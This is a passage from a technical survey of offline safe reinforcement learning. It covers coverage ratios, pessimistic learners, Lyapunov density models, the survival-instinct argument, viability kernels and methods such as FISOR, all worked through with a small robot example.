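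Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's true value is at least its value in this model, apart from errors in the starting distribution and in the known transitions. A learner therefore cannot gain much by exploiting mistakes about unknown pairs. It may lose reward if the optimal policy π* uses such pairs. With κ equal to the largest reward R, this part of the loss is at most

(2R / (1 − γ)) · E[γᵀ],

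where the hitting time T is the step at which π* first takes an unknown pair in the real environment. If it never does, T is infinite and the term is zero. The remaining terms shrink with more data and better planning.

The hitting time T connects this result to the coverage ratio. E[γᵀ] is at most the optimal policy's occupancy of the unknown pairs divided by 1 − γ, and this occupancy is at most C* times the share of unknown pairs in the data distribution. The hitting-time bound can also be useful when C* is infinite. For example, if the optimal policy takes its first unrecorded action at step 500 and γ is 0.99, γᵀ is about 0.007.

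This discounting is a disadvantage for safety, because a fall into the Pit at step 500 is as harmful as one at step 2 but has almost no effect on the bound. A safety guarantee would need to limit the probability that T occurs before the trajectory ends.

The penalty also discourages the use of unknown pairs but does not forbid it. Suppose γ = 0.9 and R = κ = 1, so HALT has a value of −10. One route uses only known pairs and is worth 5. Another is worth 6 if it avoids HALT, but has a 5 per cent chance of ending there. The second route has an average value of 0.95 × 6 − 0.05 × 10 = 5.2, so the learner chooses it. A large enough κ would reverse this choice, but no finite κ rules out every small risk.

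Rare actions also increase the amount of data needed for the finite-data guarantee. Kidambi and colleagues' proof that the learner will do at least about as well as the behaviour policy requires a number of trajectories proportional to 1/d², where d is the smallest positive occupancy of any pair under the behaviour policy. For the robot with γ = 0.9, this pair is (Ledge, fast), whose occupancy of 0.0018 gives about 300,000 trajectories, leaving out a constant and a logarithmic factor. In practice, the method did well on much harder problems, achieving the best results on 12 of 20 combinations of environment and dataset, compared with five for the strongest earlier algorithm.

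### Large state spaces

A bound proportional to the number of states, S, is useless for a robot with a camera, because the camera almost never records exactly the same image twice. The robot has to generalise across images using a class F of candidate value functions, such as those a neural network can represent. Theorists therefore look for guarantees that depend on log|F| instead of S.

Fitted Q-iteration, a well-studied algorithm, repeatedly fits a function in F to the recorded reward plus the estimated value of the next state. Xie and colleagues explain that it can find a near-optimal policy with an amount of data polynomial in log|F|, the horizon, the coefficient and 1/ε. This result requires all-policy concentrability and Bellman completeness, which means that the exact target for any function in F is also in F. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability*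 (2022) describes completeness as much stronger than realizability, the requirement that F contain the optimal value function. Adding functions to F cannot break realizability, but it can break completeness because each new function's target must also be in F.

Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that concentrability and realizability alone are not enough for efficient offline learning. Foster and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, confirmed that it also requires either more restrictive coverage conditions or stronger assumptions about the function class. They attribute the difficulty to "over-coverage", which arises when the data also contain states that the relevant policies would rarely or never visit. With linear value functions, the gap between what online and offline learners achieve can be arbitrarily large, even with a fixed number of features.

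*On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q∗-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) proves that completeness is not enough if the data covers only the optimal policy. Its counterexample resembles a building with two doors. One door gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, the other with probability 1/2 + Δ. Each door leads to a random room from its own large group, and nothing in a room shows which group it belongs to.

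Rooms behind the better door lead to a final state where the recorded action is best, while those behind the other door lead to a final state where one of two unrecorded actions earns a reward of 1, and the data are not enough to tell which. The optimal policy takes the better door and then the recorded action. The behaviour policy chooses each door half the time and always takes the recorded action, so C* is at most 2.

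F contains only four functions, and all of them correctly give every room a value of 1. The learner therefore knows what each room is worth but not which door leads to the rooms where it knows how to act. It can compare the doors' payments, which takes about 1/Δ² samples. It can also wait until the same room appears in two separate records, one of a door and one of a final state. This takes about √S samples, for the same reason that two people in a small group often share a birthday. Liu, Snyder and Wei show that the learner needs at least the order of

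(1/ε) · min{√S, 1/Δ²}

samples. With a trillion states, Δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, this is about 100,000 samples for a problem with four candidate functions and three decisions. As Δ shrinks and the number of states grows, the requirement has no upper limit. Complete trajectories would solve this particular example, because they show where each door leads, but a longer version with a similar bound defeats them too.

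The table compares the assumptions and results.

| Policies that the data cover | Assumption about values | Is efficient learning possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | Separate value for each pair, few states | Yes, with pessimism |
| All policies | Realizability and completeness | Yes |
| All policies | Realizability only | Not in general |
| Optimal policy | Realizability and completeness | Not in general |

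Liu, Snyder and Wei divide the difficulty into estimation error, which measures how well the data determine the value function, and decision complexity, which measures how hard it is to choose one policy that does well under every remaining possibility. In the door example, estimation is easy but the decision is hard. The decision becomes manageable if the best action beats every alternative by a clear margin, or if the objective penalises departures from a reference policy.

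With such a penalty, their method requires an amount of data proportional to 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁴ in the earlier bound. Reducing the error tenfold then takes 100 times as much data instead of 10,000 times. The same techniques give the first analysis of Conservative Q-Learning, a widely used pessimistic algorithm, with function approximation.

### The best ratio that an environment allows

Concentrability depends on the data, so a poor coefficient may be the fault of the dataset or of the environment. Xie and colleagues separate the two with coverability, which is the lowest all-policy coefficient that any data distribution could achieve:

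C_cov = min_μ max_{π,h,s,a} d_h^π(s, a) / μ_h(s, a).

Here d_h^π is the policy's distribution over state-action pairs at step h. Coverability is a property of the environment and the class of policies. It is at most the number of states times the number of actions, and it can be far lower. For example, a video game may have billions of possible screen images but only a few hundred underlying situations. Coverability then depends on the number of situations.

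For the robot, coverability is 3 if we count only the states where it chooses an action. Start has three actions, and for each one there is a policy that always takes it. A data distribution has to divide its probability among the three actions, so at least one receives no more than a third. The same is true of the three pairs available at the second step.

This value requires a separate data distribution for each step. A single behaviour policy can achieve at best 4, by going to the Ledge half the time, choosing the Hall and the shortcut a quarter of the time each, and splitting its visits to the Ledge equally between "careful" and "fast". Because it has to cover every policy, including the dangerous ones, it would fall into the Pit on one trajectory in eight, compared with one in a hundred for the original.

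Xie and colleagues prove that low coverability makes online learning efficient even when the best data distribution is unknown. They analyze GOLF, an existing optimistic algorithm that keeps a set of plausible value functions and follows the one that predicts the most reward. Under Bellman completeness and with total reward scaled to at most 1, GOLF's cumulative loss over T trajectories is at most of order H√(C_cov·T), up to logarithmic factors, including log|F|. The bound on average loss per trajectory therefore falls in proportion to 1/√T, up to the same factors.

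The existence of data that cover one optimal policy does not have the same effect, because every environment has such a distribution in the optimal policy's own occupancy, which gives C* = 1. An offline learner benefits when it receives these data, but an online learner still has to find the policy. An optimistic learner would find it by trying uncertain actions, so low coverability makes its exploration efficient but does not make it safe.

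### What the data must cover to satisfy a constraint

Adding a cost constraint creates a new coverage problem. A common method puts a weight on the cost, raising the weight when the current policy's cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. The learner must therefore estimate the cost of every policy it considers along the way, and the data may contain little information about many of them. If the robot's learner briefly considers the always-fast policy, it has to estimate that policy's cost from about two uses of "fast".

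Ko and colleagues avoid this requirement with an algorithm called PDOCRL, which searches over both policies and weights w(s, a) for the recorded transitions. The weights for an optimal feasible policy (the best policy that satisfies the constraints) equal its occupancy divided by the data distribution. The user supplies an upper bound on C* for this policy, and the algorithm considers only weights up to that bound. This limits how heavily any estimate can count a state-action pair relative to its share of the data.

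The data need to cover only this one policy. With n samples, the algorithm's policy falls short of the optimal reward, and of each constraint, by at most the order of

C* · √(log(I·|W|·|Π|·|Q| / δ) / n),

with probability at least 1 − δ. I is the number of constraints, and W, Π and Q are the classes of weights, policies and value functions. The reward and constraint signals are discounted averages between 0 and 1. The required number of samples therefore grows as C*²/ε².

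Suppose each step in the Pit has cost 1 and γ is 0.9. The discounted average cost is then 0.81 times the probability of entering the Pit, so an error of 0.01 in this probability corresponds to ε = 0.0081. If the Hall policy is the best feasible one, C*²/ε² is about 19,000. If only the Ledge with "careful" were feasible, it would be about 2.4 million. The actual sample sizes would also include constants and logarithms, but the guarantee requires much more data when the only safe route is rarely recorded.

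The theorem makes weak assumptions about the data but strong ones about the function classes. Q must contain the value functions of every policy in Π, including certain combinations of reward and constraint values. Ko and colleagues show that without such a condition the algorithm's equations can have false solutions, even if the classes contain the optimal policy and its values.

In tests on eight simulated control tasks, PDOCRL was the only one of eight methods whose average cost stayed within the limit on every task. Across all tasks, its cost averaged 0.30 of the limit and its normalised reward averaged 0.30. The method with the next lowest cost, which imitates only safe trajectories, averaged 0.82 of the limit and earned a reward of 0.52. On three tasks PDOCRL earned almost no reward or negative reward, so part of its safety may come from doing very little. On two others its average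 cost was close to the limit and varied widely, which suggests that some runs exceeded the limit.

The theorem also permits a small violation of the limit. A user can compensate by tightening the limit by the same amount, provided that the data still cover an optimal policy for the tighter limit. Ko and colleagues assume that some policy satisfies every constraint with a positive margin φ, and their bounds on the constraint weights grow as 1/φ. If the robot must never enter the Pit, the permitted cost is zero and the limit cannot be tightened. Even a perfectly safe policy then has no margin, so the theorem does not apply.

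## Staying within the data over a whole trajectory

A coverage ratio describes a complete policy, but a controller that chooses its actions one at a time needs a rule it can apply at each step. Kang and colleagues show that a well-covered action can lead to a state in which no action is well covered, so a controller that accepts any action the data cover well enough can still end up outside the data.

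The robot has this problem at Start. With γ = 0.9, going to the Ledge has a discounted occupancy of 0.01. The level set with c = 0.0075 therefore includes this move but neither of the actions available at the Ledge.

### Sets that a controller never has to leave

Control theorists call a set of states control-invariant if, from every state in it, some sequence of actions keeps the system inside forever. Kang and colleagues extend this definition to state-action pairs, calling a set of pairs invariant if, after any pair in it, the controller can keep choosing actions forever without leaving the set. The robot's level set at c = 0.0075 is not invariant, because it contains the move from Start to the Ledge.

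A standard tool for finding invariant sets is the control Lyapunov function. It gives each state an energy, which is zero at one resting point and positive everywhere else, and from every state some action keeps the energy from rising. All states with energy below a given level therefore form an invariant set. A Lyapunov density model replaces the resting point with the data. For a deterministic system with next state f(s, a) and data density P(s, a), it is a continuous function G(s, a) that meets two conditions:

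1. After every pair (s, a), some next action a′ satisfies G(f(s, a), a′) ≤ G(s, a).
2. For every pair, G(s, a) ≥ −log P(s, a).

The main theorem is that each sub-level set of G, meaning all pairs with G(s, a) ≤ −log c, is invariant and contains only pairs with a density of at least c. If a pair is in the set, then by the first condition there is a next action that does not increase G, so the next pair is also in the set, and the same holds at every later step. The second condition gives −log P(s, a) ≤ −log c for each pair in the set, which means P(s, a) ≥ c.

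Many functions meet both conditions, but some have needlessly small sub-level sets. The one with the largest possible sets is

G(s₀, a₀) = min over a₁, a₂, … of max over t ≥ 0 of −log P(sₜ, aₜ),

provided that this function is continuous. The maximum picks out the least familiar pair on a path, and the minimum chooses the path on which that pair is as familiar as possible. To compute G, a program starts with −log P(s, a) for every pair and repeats the update

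G(s, a) ← max{−log P(s, a), minₐ′ G(f(s, a), a′)}.

Each round looks one step further ahead. The values can only rise, and they converge to the formula above wherever it is finite.

The table shows the result for the robot, converted from logarithms back to probabilities. The outcome of "fast" is random, but both outcomes are more common in the data than "fast" itself, so the value of "fast" is the same whichever outcome occurs.

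| Pair | Probability in the data | Lowest probability on the best path | Density rule, c = 0.0075 | Lyapunov density model, c = 0.0075 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, Hall | 0.09 | 0.081 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Start, Ledge | 0.01 | 0.0072 | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Hall, on to the Dock | 0.081 | 0.081 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ledge, careful | 0.0072 | 0.0072 | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Ledge, fast | 0.0018 | 0.0018 | Not allowed | Not allowed |
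| Dock, stay | 0.8019 | 0.8019 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Pit, stay | 0.0081 | 0.0081 | Allowed | Allowed |

The two rules differ only on the move to the Ledge, which leads to a dead end. Both allow the robot to stay in the Pit, because once there it can remain forever at a probability of 0.0081. Invariance guarantees that the robot stays in familiar states, and the Pit is familiar enough to qualify.

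### Why planning further ahead is not enough

Many controllers plan H steps ahead with a learned model, take the first action and then plan again. They can apply the density rule to all H planned steps, but Kang and colleagues prove that for every H there is a dataset on which this fails, even if the planner knows the dynamics and the density exactly.

Suppose H = 10 and an agent starts at position 0 on a number line, where it earns a reward for moving right. The ten moves right from positions 0 to 9 each make up 1/22 of the data, as do the ten moves left from positions 0 to −9 and the action "stay" at −10. The last 1/22 is spread evenly over 1,000 different actions at position 10, so each has a probability of 1/22,000. A planner that looks ten moves ahead finds ten well-covered moves to the right and takes the first. The only recorded action at positions 1 to 9 is to move right, so the agent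 ends up at position 10, where no action is well covered. The Lyapunov density model rules out the first move right, because the minimum probability along every path from there is 1/22,000 or less. Moving left to −10 and staying there keeps the probability of each action at 1/22 forever.

Unstable systems create the same trap more gradually. Suppose a position s changes to 1.1·s + a at each step, and the data cover positions from −10 to 10 but only corrections a no larger than 0.1 in size. A correction can cancel the growth only if 0.1·|s| ≤ 0.1, so the controller can stay within the data indefinitely only if it starts between −1 and 1, a tenth of the covered range. From 1.01, the position leaves the covered range after 72 steps even with the best corrections, and a planner that looks 20 steps ahead would not detect this.

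Kang and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional linear system that spirals outwards if left alone. Their first dataset pairs states from the whole region with random actions centred on zero. Small actions are common in it, but they can hold the system only near the origin, so the invariant set at a high density is tiny. The second dataset comes from a noisy controller that stabilises the system, and its invariant set keeps most of the high-density region. A count of covered states would not show this difference, because it lies in the actions. The calculation used a grid of about four million state-action pairs and took about a minute on a laptop.

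### Experiments with Lyapunov density models

Larger problems require neural networks. Kang and colleagues train one network to estimate the density, another to estimate G, and a policy that picks the action with the lowest estimated G. Because the update takes a minimum over actions, it tends to select unrecorded actions whose estimated G is too low, which is extrapolation error with the sign reversed. They therefore add a training term that raises the estimate for such actions.

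The experiments tested the method on three simulated tasks. Hopper had to reach a chosen position, a lunar lander had to land on a chosen pad, and a controller had to keep a patient's blood glucose near a target. The datasets contained 8.5 million, 1.65 million and one million transitions. In each task a planner drew random actions (8,000 for the lander and 1,024 for the others), discarded those that broke the constraint and chose the best of those remaining. If none was left, a backup policy took over. The competing methods used a density threshold, a limit on the disagreement among five learned models of the dynamics, or no constraint.

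With five random seeds per task, the Lyapunov density model earned the most reward on all three tasks, and the unconstrained planner rarely succeeded. The results depended heavily on the threshold. With a loose threshold Hopper fell over, with a medium one it hopped to its goal, and with the strictest one it stayed within the data by standing still, so it never reached the goal.

Two details of the set-up probably favoured the new method. The planner looked only one step ahead, where a density threshold is weakest. Before training G for Hopper and the lander, the researchers also assigned very low density to the points where an episode ended early. The density threshold used the density model's output without this change, so the comparison partly measures the value of knowing where failures occur.

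### What the guarantee depends on

The theorem assumes that G is exact, and G depends on the density P. Kang and colleagues extend the guarantee to learned models whose estimate of log P is off by at most a fixed amount at every state-action pair. This condition is hard to meet because density estimates are least reliable where data are scarce, which is where the constraint needs them. A weaker version lets the error exceed this bound on a small fraction of the state-action space, but its guarantee holds only with high probability.

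Errors in fitting G grow by a factor of R/((1 − γ)·c). Here R is the largest factor by which any path can raise the density above its starting value, and γ is a discount factor used in training. With R = 10, γ = 0.99 and c = 0.01, the factor is 100,000. An average fitting error of 0.00001 then lowers the guaranteed density by a factor of 2.7 at the first step.

Discounting weakens the guarantee even without fitting errors, because the guaranteed density at step t is c raised to the power γ⁻ᵗ. For the same γ and c, it falls from 0.01 to about 0.000003 over 100 steps. The researchers avoided this decay for Hopper and the lander by setting γ to 1, but the theory then requires another assumption about where the system eventually settles.

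The other important assumption is that the dynamics are deterministic. When an action has random outcomes, a network trained by least squares learns the average over them. Suppose a common action leads with probability 0.9 to a state where the best action has a density of 0.1, and otherwise to a state where the best action has a density of one in a million, because operators usually stopped recording before that point. The average of −log P is 3.45, so the action passes a threshold of c = 0.03, although it takes the system far outside the data one time in ten. An extension for partly hidden states has the same limitation, because it follows the expected next observation and adds an error term for the variation around it.

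Two later works allow random dynamics, but neither guarantees that a trajectory stays above a chosen density. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) replaces the density threshold with the support and limits the probability of leaving it. *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Jiang and Tan) averages the log density over possible next states, but only one step ahead. It estimates the density with a learned model, so the accuracy of the estimate remains a problem.

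### The survival instinct argument

Li and colleagues argue that ordinary pessimistic learners already tend to stay within the data in the long run, without any separate constraint. They call this tendency a survival instinct. The argument has four premises:

1. A sufficiently pessimistic learner finds a policy that does well under many reward functions at once, namely all those that match the recorded rewards on the support and take any value down to a low limit elsewhere. "Well" means nearly as well as any policy that the data cover.
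2. One of these functions subtracts a large penalty for every pair outside the support. A policy that does well under it must rarely leave the support. The learner is therefore approximately maximising the recorded reward subject to the constraint of never leaving.
3. Some policy can meet this constraint. This follows from the assumption that the data cover an optimal policy, so its concentrability coefficient is finite.
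4. If the support contains only safe states, a policy that stays inside it is safe.

The resulting safety bound is

(1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(the policy has left the support by step t) ≤ O(ι),

where ι shrinks towards zero as the pessimism and the dataset grow. The argument for safety doesn't require the recorded rewards to be correct.

The left side equals E[γᵀ], where T is the step at which the policy first leaves the support, so it has the same weakness as the hitting-time term for MOReL. If γ is 0.99 and the left side is at most 0.001, the probability of leaving within 300 steps is at most about 2 per cent. The same calculation gives a bound above 1 for 1,000 steps, which is uninformative.

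A small grid world shows how survival differs from imitation. An agent has to reach a key, which is an absorbing state, and avoid lava. Recording stopped early whenever a trajectory touched the lava. A pessimistic learner gives a low value to whatever would follow a trajectory that was cut short, so it prefers paths that continue. It reached the key even when its rewards were wrong, whereas behaviour cloning failed on the same data.

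For a policy trained on wrong rewards to perform well, the data must also have what Li and colleagues call positive data bias, meaning that every policy that nearly solves the constrained problem also does well under the true reward. Data from an optimal policy have this bias because a policy can stay within them only by acting optimally. Data from poor policies can also have it if longer trajectories are better, as in the grid world.

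### Training with wrong rewards

To test this, Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. They replaced the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. In Hopper, the negated reward penalises both staying upright and moving forward.

The table shows results for ATAC, an algorithm proven to be pessimistic, on five D4RL datasets. The "medium" data come from a moderately good policy, the "medium-replay" data from many policies of varying quality, and the "medium-expert" data from a moderately good policy and an expert. Each cell gives the score, then the average episode length in steps, up to 1,000. Halfcheetah episodes never end early.

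| Dataset | Behaviour policy | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 / 457 | 84.8 / 808 | 94.0 / 1,000 | 92.3 / 999 | 91.5 / 998 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 / 197 | 101.5 / 1,000 | 65.7 / 905 | 77.2 / 909 | 48.1 / 910 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 / 840 | 86.8 / 977 | 76.6 / 1,000 | 76.8 / 998 | 72.7 / 1,000 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 14.8 / 276 | 85.7 / 923 | 67.2 / 968 | 66.5 / 968 | 42.3 / 817 |
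| Halfcheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 / 1,000 | 91.5 / 1,000 | 46.4 / 1,000 | 44.9 / 1,000 | 41.0 / 1,000 |

On Hopper's medium data, training with any of the three wrong rewards gave better scores than training with the true one, and the robot almost never fell. Falls had cut the worse trajectories in these data short, so longer trajectories were nearly always better. Halfcheetah's trajectories all have the same length, so length does not indicate quality. With wrong rewards, ATAC did worse there than the policy that produced the data.

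Broader data made the learner more sensitive to wrong rewards. With the true reward, ATAC scored 101.5 on Hopper's varied medium-replay data and 84.8 on its medium data. With the negated reward, it scored 48.1 on medium-replay and 91.5 on medium. Varied data contain many ways to stay upright, some of which achieve little else. PSPI, another pessimistic algorithm, kept Hopper upright for the full 1,000 steps on the medium-replay data with the negated reward but scored only 31.0, about what Hopper would earn by standing still.

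Li and colleagues therefore recommend training on wrong rewards as a control in offline experiments. They propose a score that divides the best possible return by the gap between that return and the worst of the three wrong-reward results. A high score means that an algorithm can do well on the benchmark without learning much from the rewards. If the best possible return is an expert's 100, the score is about 11.8 for Hopper's medium data and about 1.9 for its medium-replay data.

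Recording conventions can create the bias. In Meta-World, a benchmark of tasks for a robot arm, the researchers ended each successful trajectory with a signal that the learner treats as permanent success. When trained with the negated reward, ATAC inserted a peg in 92 per cent of attempts, compared with 82 per cent with the true reward and 58 per cent for behaviour cloning. Without that signal, all trajectories would have the same length and the data would generally have no positive bias.

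Two features of the experiments make the results look stronger than they are. For each dataset and reward type, the researchers chose the degree of pessimism that scored best in the simulator under the true reward. Someone without a correct reward could not do this. They also removed from the wrong-reward datasets the transitions in which Hopper and Walker2d fell, so the learner had no examples of falling. This hardly affected ATAC, but it disrupted Conservative Q-Learning, whose score on Walker2d's medium data dropped from 81.4 to 2.1 even with the true reward. Conservative Q-Learning's score of 2.0 with zero reward is therefore weak evidence about its sensitivity to rewards.

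### How well the premises hold

Li and colleagues prove the first premise for several algorithms, but the proof does not account for how hard it may be to find a policy that survives. It also does not cover conservative Q-learning or implicit Q-learning, whose agents often fell no later than the behaviour policy did.

The robot's data do not meet the condition in the fourth premise, because their support includes the Pit. The safety result therefore does not apply to them, however rare the Pit is.

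We also cannot confirm from a finite dataset that the support is safe. If a hundred trajectories contain no unsafe state, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the behaviour policy enters one on fewer than about 3 per cent of trajectories. A new policy may enter unsafe states far more often.

Li and colleagues suggest removing unsafe states from the data before training. In a deterministic environment, deleting a transition into an unsafe state also deletes all evidence for the action that caused it, so a pessimistic learner tends to avoid that action. In a random environment, the uses of the action that happened to end safely remain. Ten thousand robot trajectories contain about 200 uses of "fast", half of which end in the Pit. Deleting those leaves about 100 uses that all reach the Dock, and a pessimistic learner would then estimate the success rate of "fast" at 97 per cent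 or more. A better filter would keep the transition into the Pit and delete only what follows, so that the Pit appears as a next state with no recorded actions.

The researchers tested their own filter on 16 datasets from SafetyGymnasium, a set of simulated navigation tasks in which robots incur costs for unsafe behaviour. They removed every transition with a cost and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on nine datasets and PSPI on six. The best specialised safe algorithm for each dataset, trained on all the data, stayed within the limit on seven. But on the four datasets in which a robot has to drive in circles, ATAC's cost was 2.8 to 6 times the limit, while the specialised algorithms' costs were 0.7 to 2.5 times the limit.

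The limit was a total cost of about 34 per episode, so an agent could count as safe even if it repeatedly did things that appeared nowhere in its training data. The results, from three random seeds per dataset, support the claim that average cost was moderate, but they are far from showing that a policy visits only safe states.

Data bias can also be harmful. If the robot's operators often ended trips through the Hall early to change a battery, the longest records would come from the Ledge, and a learner that favours long records would go there. Li and colleagues warn that when the bias conflicts with the user's intention, even the right reward may not produce the right behaviour. They are particularly concerned about social biases in the data, because relabelling the rewards would not easily correct these. They also note that their experiments did not include model-based algorithms or image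 data. However, they see an advantage in fields such as medicine, where a learner might acquire good behaviour without anyone first collecting examples of harm.

### Returning after leaving the data

All these methods try to keep the agent within the data. A gust of wind or a modelling error can still push it into a state that the dataset lacks, where a policy trained only on recorded states may behave arbitrarily. Out-of-distribution state correction trains the policy to bring the agent back to states the dataset covers.

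Most such methods add random noise to a recorded state, compute the policy's action in the altered state, and adjust the policy so that the next state resembles those the behaviour policy would reach from the original state. SDC matches the two distributions of next states directly, while OSR and SCAS use separately trained models of the dynamics. Jiang and colleagues (AAAI 2026) object that strict matching rules out other good routes back to the data and that errors in a separate model accumulate.

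Their method, Density-Aware Safety Perception (DASP), drops the requirement to reach particular states. It favours actions that make

E[log d(s′)]

large, where s′ is the next state and d is the behaviour policy's discounted occupancy. A single model predicts s′ and estimates a lower bound on its log density. The policy's training objective is the usual Q-value plus a multiple of this density score. The score stops rising above a threshold, so the policy gains nothing by seeking out the most common states once it is in a sufficiently familiar one.

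The table gives average scores on 15 D4RL datasets of walking and running robots and six AntMaze datasets, with four random seeds each.

| Method | Walking and running | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|
| DASP | 89.0 | 68.6 |
| OSR | 86.2 | 64.3 |
| RORL, which makes value estimates robust to small changes in the state | 85.7 | 65.1 |
| SCAS | 76.3 | 68.5 |
| SDC | 70.2 | 48.2 |
| Conservative Q-Learning | 67.4 | 36.3 |

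DASP had the highest score on 11 of the 15 walking and running datasets but on only two of the six mazes. Its lead of 0.1 over SCAS on AntMaze means little because the reported variation on single mazes is 3 to 9 points. These scores measure total reward in ordinary runs, in which an agent may rarely be far from the data, so they are indirect evidence about recovery.

The method still relies on a dynamics model that is trained on the same data but applied outside them. Adding noise to recorded states produces mostly nearby states, so the training is less relevant to an agent that has strayed far. Because DASP looks only one step ahead, its density score can favour a familiar state that leads to a dead end, although the Q-value may correct this.

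Jiang and colleagues use "safe" to mean "in a region of high data density", but for the robot, high density can conflict with actual safety. With γ = 0.99, the discounted occupancy of the Pit is 0.0098 and that of the Ledge is 0.00099, because the robot stays in the Pit. If the robot were knocked to a point between them, the density score would favour the Pit, unless the threshold were low enough to count both as familiar.

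## Separating safe states from familiar ones

Familiarity and safety are separate properties, and the robot's data contain every combination of the two.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| In the dataset | The Hall, the Dock, "careful" at the Ledge | The Pit, in 63% of datasets of 100 trajectories |
| Not in the dataset | "Shortcut" at Start | The Pit, in the other 37% |

Labeling the Pit as unsafe is enough to stop a learner from accepting it just because it is familiar. Establishing that the shortcut is safe is harder, because the learner can't tell from a label on the Dock that the shortcut leads there.

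The Ledge fits the table less neatly, because whether it is safe depends on what the robot can do next.

### The viability kernel

Control theorists handle such cases with the viability kernel, the largest set of states from which a system can avoid safety violations forever. They compute it backwards. Let K₀ be the set of all states that are not themselves unsafe. Each later set keeps only the states from which some action is certain to lead back into the previous set:

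Kₖ₊₁ = {s ∈ Kₖ : some action a gives P(Kₖ | s, a) = 1}.

Kₖ therefore contains the states from which the system can stay safe for at least k more steps. Wang and Zhang (2026) prove in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that these sets shrink towards the viability kernel if K₀ is closed, the set of actions is closed and bounded, and the transition probabilities vary continuously.

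For the robot, K₀ consists of Start, the Hall, the Ledge and the Dock. No round removes the Ledge, because "careful" always leads to the Dock, so K₀ is already the kernel. The kernel happens to equal the threshold set at β = 0.05, but unlike that set, it does not depend on the behaviour policy.

More than one round may be necessary. Suppose a robot on a steep ramp cannot brake and slides one position closer to a pit at each step. The first round removes the position next to the pit, the second removes the position behind it, and so on up the ramp. A robot three positions away is still in K₂, since it will be safe for two more steps, but it is not in K₃, since it will fall into the pit on the third.

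The kernel is control-invariant, like the sets that Kang and colleagues construct from data density, but it requires each state to be safe rather than familiar. It also determines which actions to allow: those certain to lead back into the kernel, which include "careful" but not "fast". Even an action that fails once in a billion uses doesn't qualify, so the kernel can be very small or empty in a noisy environment.

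### Learning the kernel as a value

The recursion needs the transition probabilities, which an offline learner doesn't have. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, estimate the kernel from recorded transitions instead. Their algorithm, FISOR, adapts Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory. It starts from a function h(s) that is positive in unsafe states and zero or negative elsewhere, and defines the value of a state as

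V(s) = min over policies of max over t ≥ 0 of h(sₜ).

V(s) is the worst value of h that the best policy has to encounter. A state is feasible if V(s) ≤ 0, because some policy then avoids every violation. Zheng and colleagues explain that an ordinary total cost would make a poor test. Costs cannot be negative, so a safe state must have a total of exactly zero, which a neural network with small errors will rarely output. According to Keswani and colleagues, who reuse FISOR's construction, h is −1 in safe states and 25 in unsafe ones. An estimate of −0.9 for a safe state is slightly wrong but gives the right classification.

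The learner fits a hazard value for each recorded state-action pair with the update

Q(s, a) ← (1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · max{h(s), V(s′)},

where V(s′) should be the lowest hazard value of any action at the next state s′. To avoid extrapolation error from unrecorded actions, FISOR uses reversed expectile regression. It fits V(s) to the hazard values of the recorded actions by least squares, but gives weight τ to values below V(s) and only 1 − τ to values above it. With τ close to 1, the result settles near the lowest recorded value.

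At the Ledge, with γ = 0.99 and enough data, "careful" has a hazard value of −1 and "fast" has one of about 11.9. The behaviour policy chooses "careful" four times as often as "fast". Equal weights would give the Ledge a value of 1.6 and wrongly make it infeasible, while τ = 0.9 gives −0.65. But if the operators had chosen "careful" only 5 per cent of the time, the same τ would give 7.7 and make the Ledge infeasible, even though "careful" would be just as safe. The estimated set therefore depends on how often the data contain the safe action.

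Discounting also moves the boundary. If a violation is unavoidable in k steps, the update gives a value of 26γᵏ − 1. With γ = 0.99, this is negative from k = 325 onwards, so a state counts as feasible if its unavoidable violation is that far away. Zheng and colleagues rely on a result that this error disappears as γ approaches 1. Random outcomes cause another error, because least squares averages over them. By the same formula, this version of h gives a negative hazard value to an action that leads to the Pit with probability below 1 in 26 and otherwise to a safe state, even though FISOR's stated constraint is zero violations.

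Once it has these values, FISOR trains its policy to maximise reward in feasible states and minimise violations in infeasible ones. In feasible states, it uses only actions with a hazard value of at most zero. The policy is a diffusion model, a type of generative network, that imitates recorded actions, weighting them differently in feasible and infeasible states. Because the hazard values don't depend on the policy, FISOR can train them separately from it, which avoids the instability of balancing reward, safety and closeness to the data in one objective.

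Keswani and colleagues keep these hazard values but change how the policy uses them. They use the gradient of the value itself instead of weights that grow exponentially with an action's estimated advantage. Those exponential weights magnify estimation errors. When the current state is close to infeasible, their policy also samples from a narrower range of likely actions. Their method, FOCAL, met the cost limit on every task they tested.

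### The DSRL benchmark

Most of these methods are tested on the DSRL benchmark. Each of its 38 tasks has a simulator and a fixed dataset that records a cost for every transition. Twenty-one tasks come from SafetyGym and mainly involve navigating around hazards or running below a speed limit. In the eight BulletGym tasks, a ball, car, drone or four-legged robot has to run down a corridor or move in a circle without leaving a permitted area. The nine MetaDrive tasks simulate driving, with costs for collisions and leaving the road.

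Researchers usually report a policy's average cost per episode divided by a limit, and the policy passes if this normalised cost is at most 1. With a limit of 10, a policy that averages a cost of 9 per episode passes. This tests the expected-cost constraint, which is much weaker than requiring membership of the viability kernel.

FISOR was the only method that stayed within the limit on every task Zheng and colleagues selected. In a later comparison on 17 tasks, Wang and Zhang found that FISOR exceeded the limit on one, a driving task with dense traffic.

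### Learning the kernel as a series of sets

Wang and Zhang follow the backward recursion more literally. Their method, MoViL, trains a separate classifier for each horizon:

1. Start with the set of states that are not unsafe.
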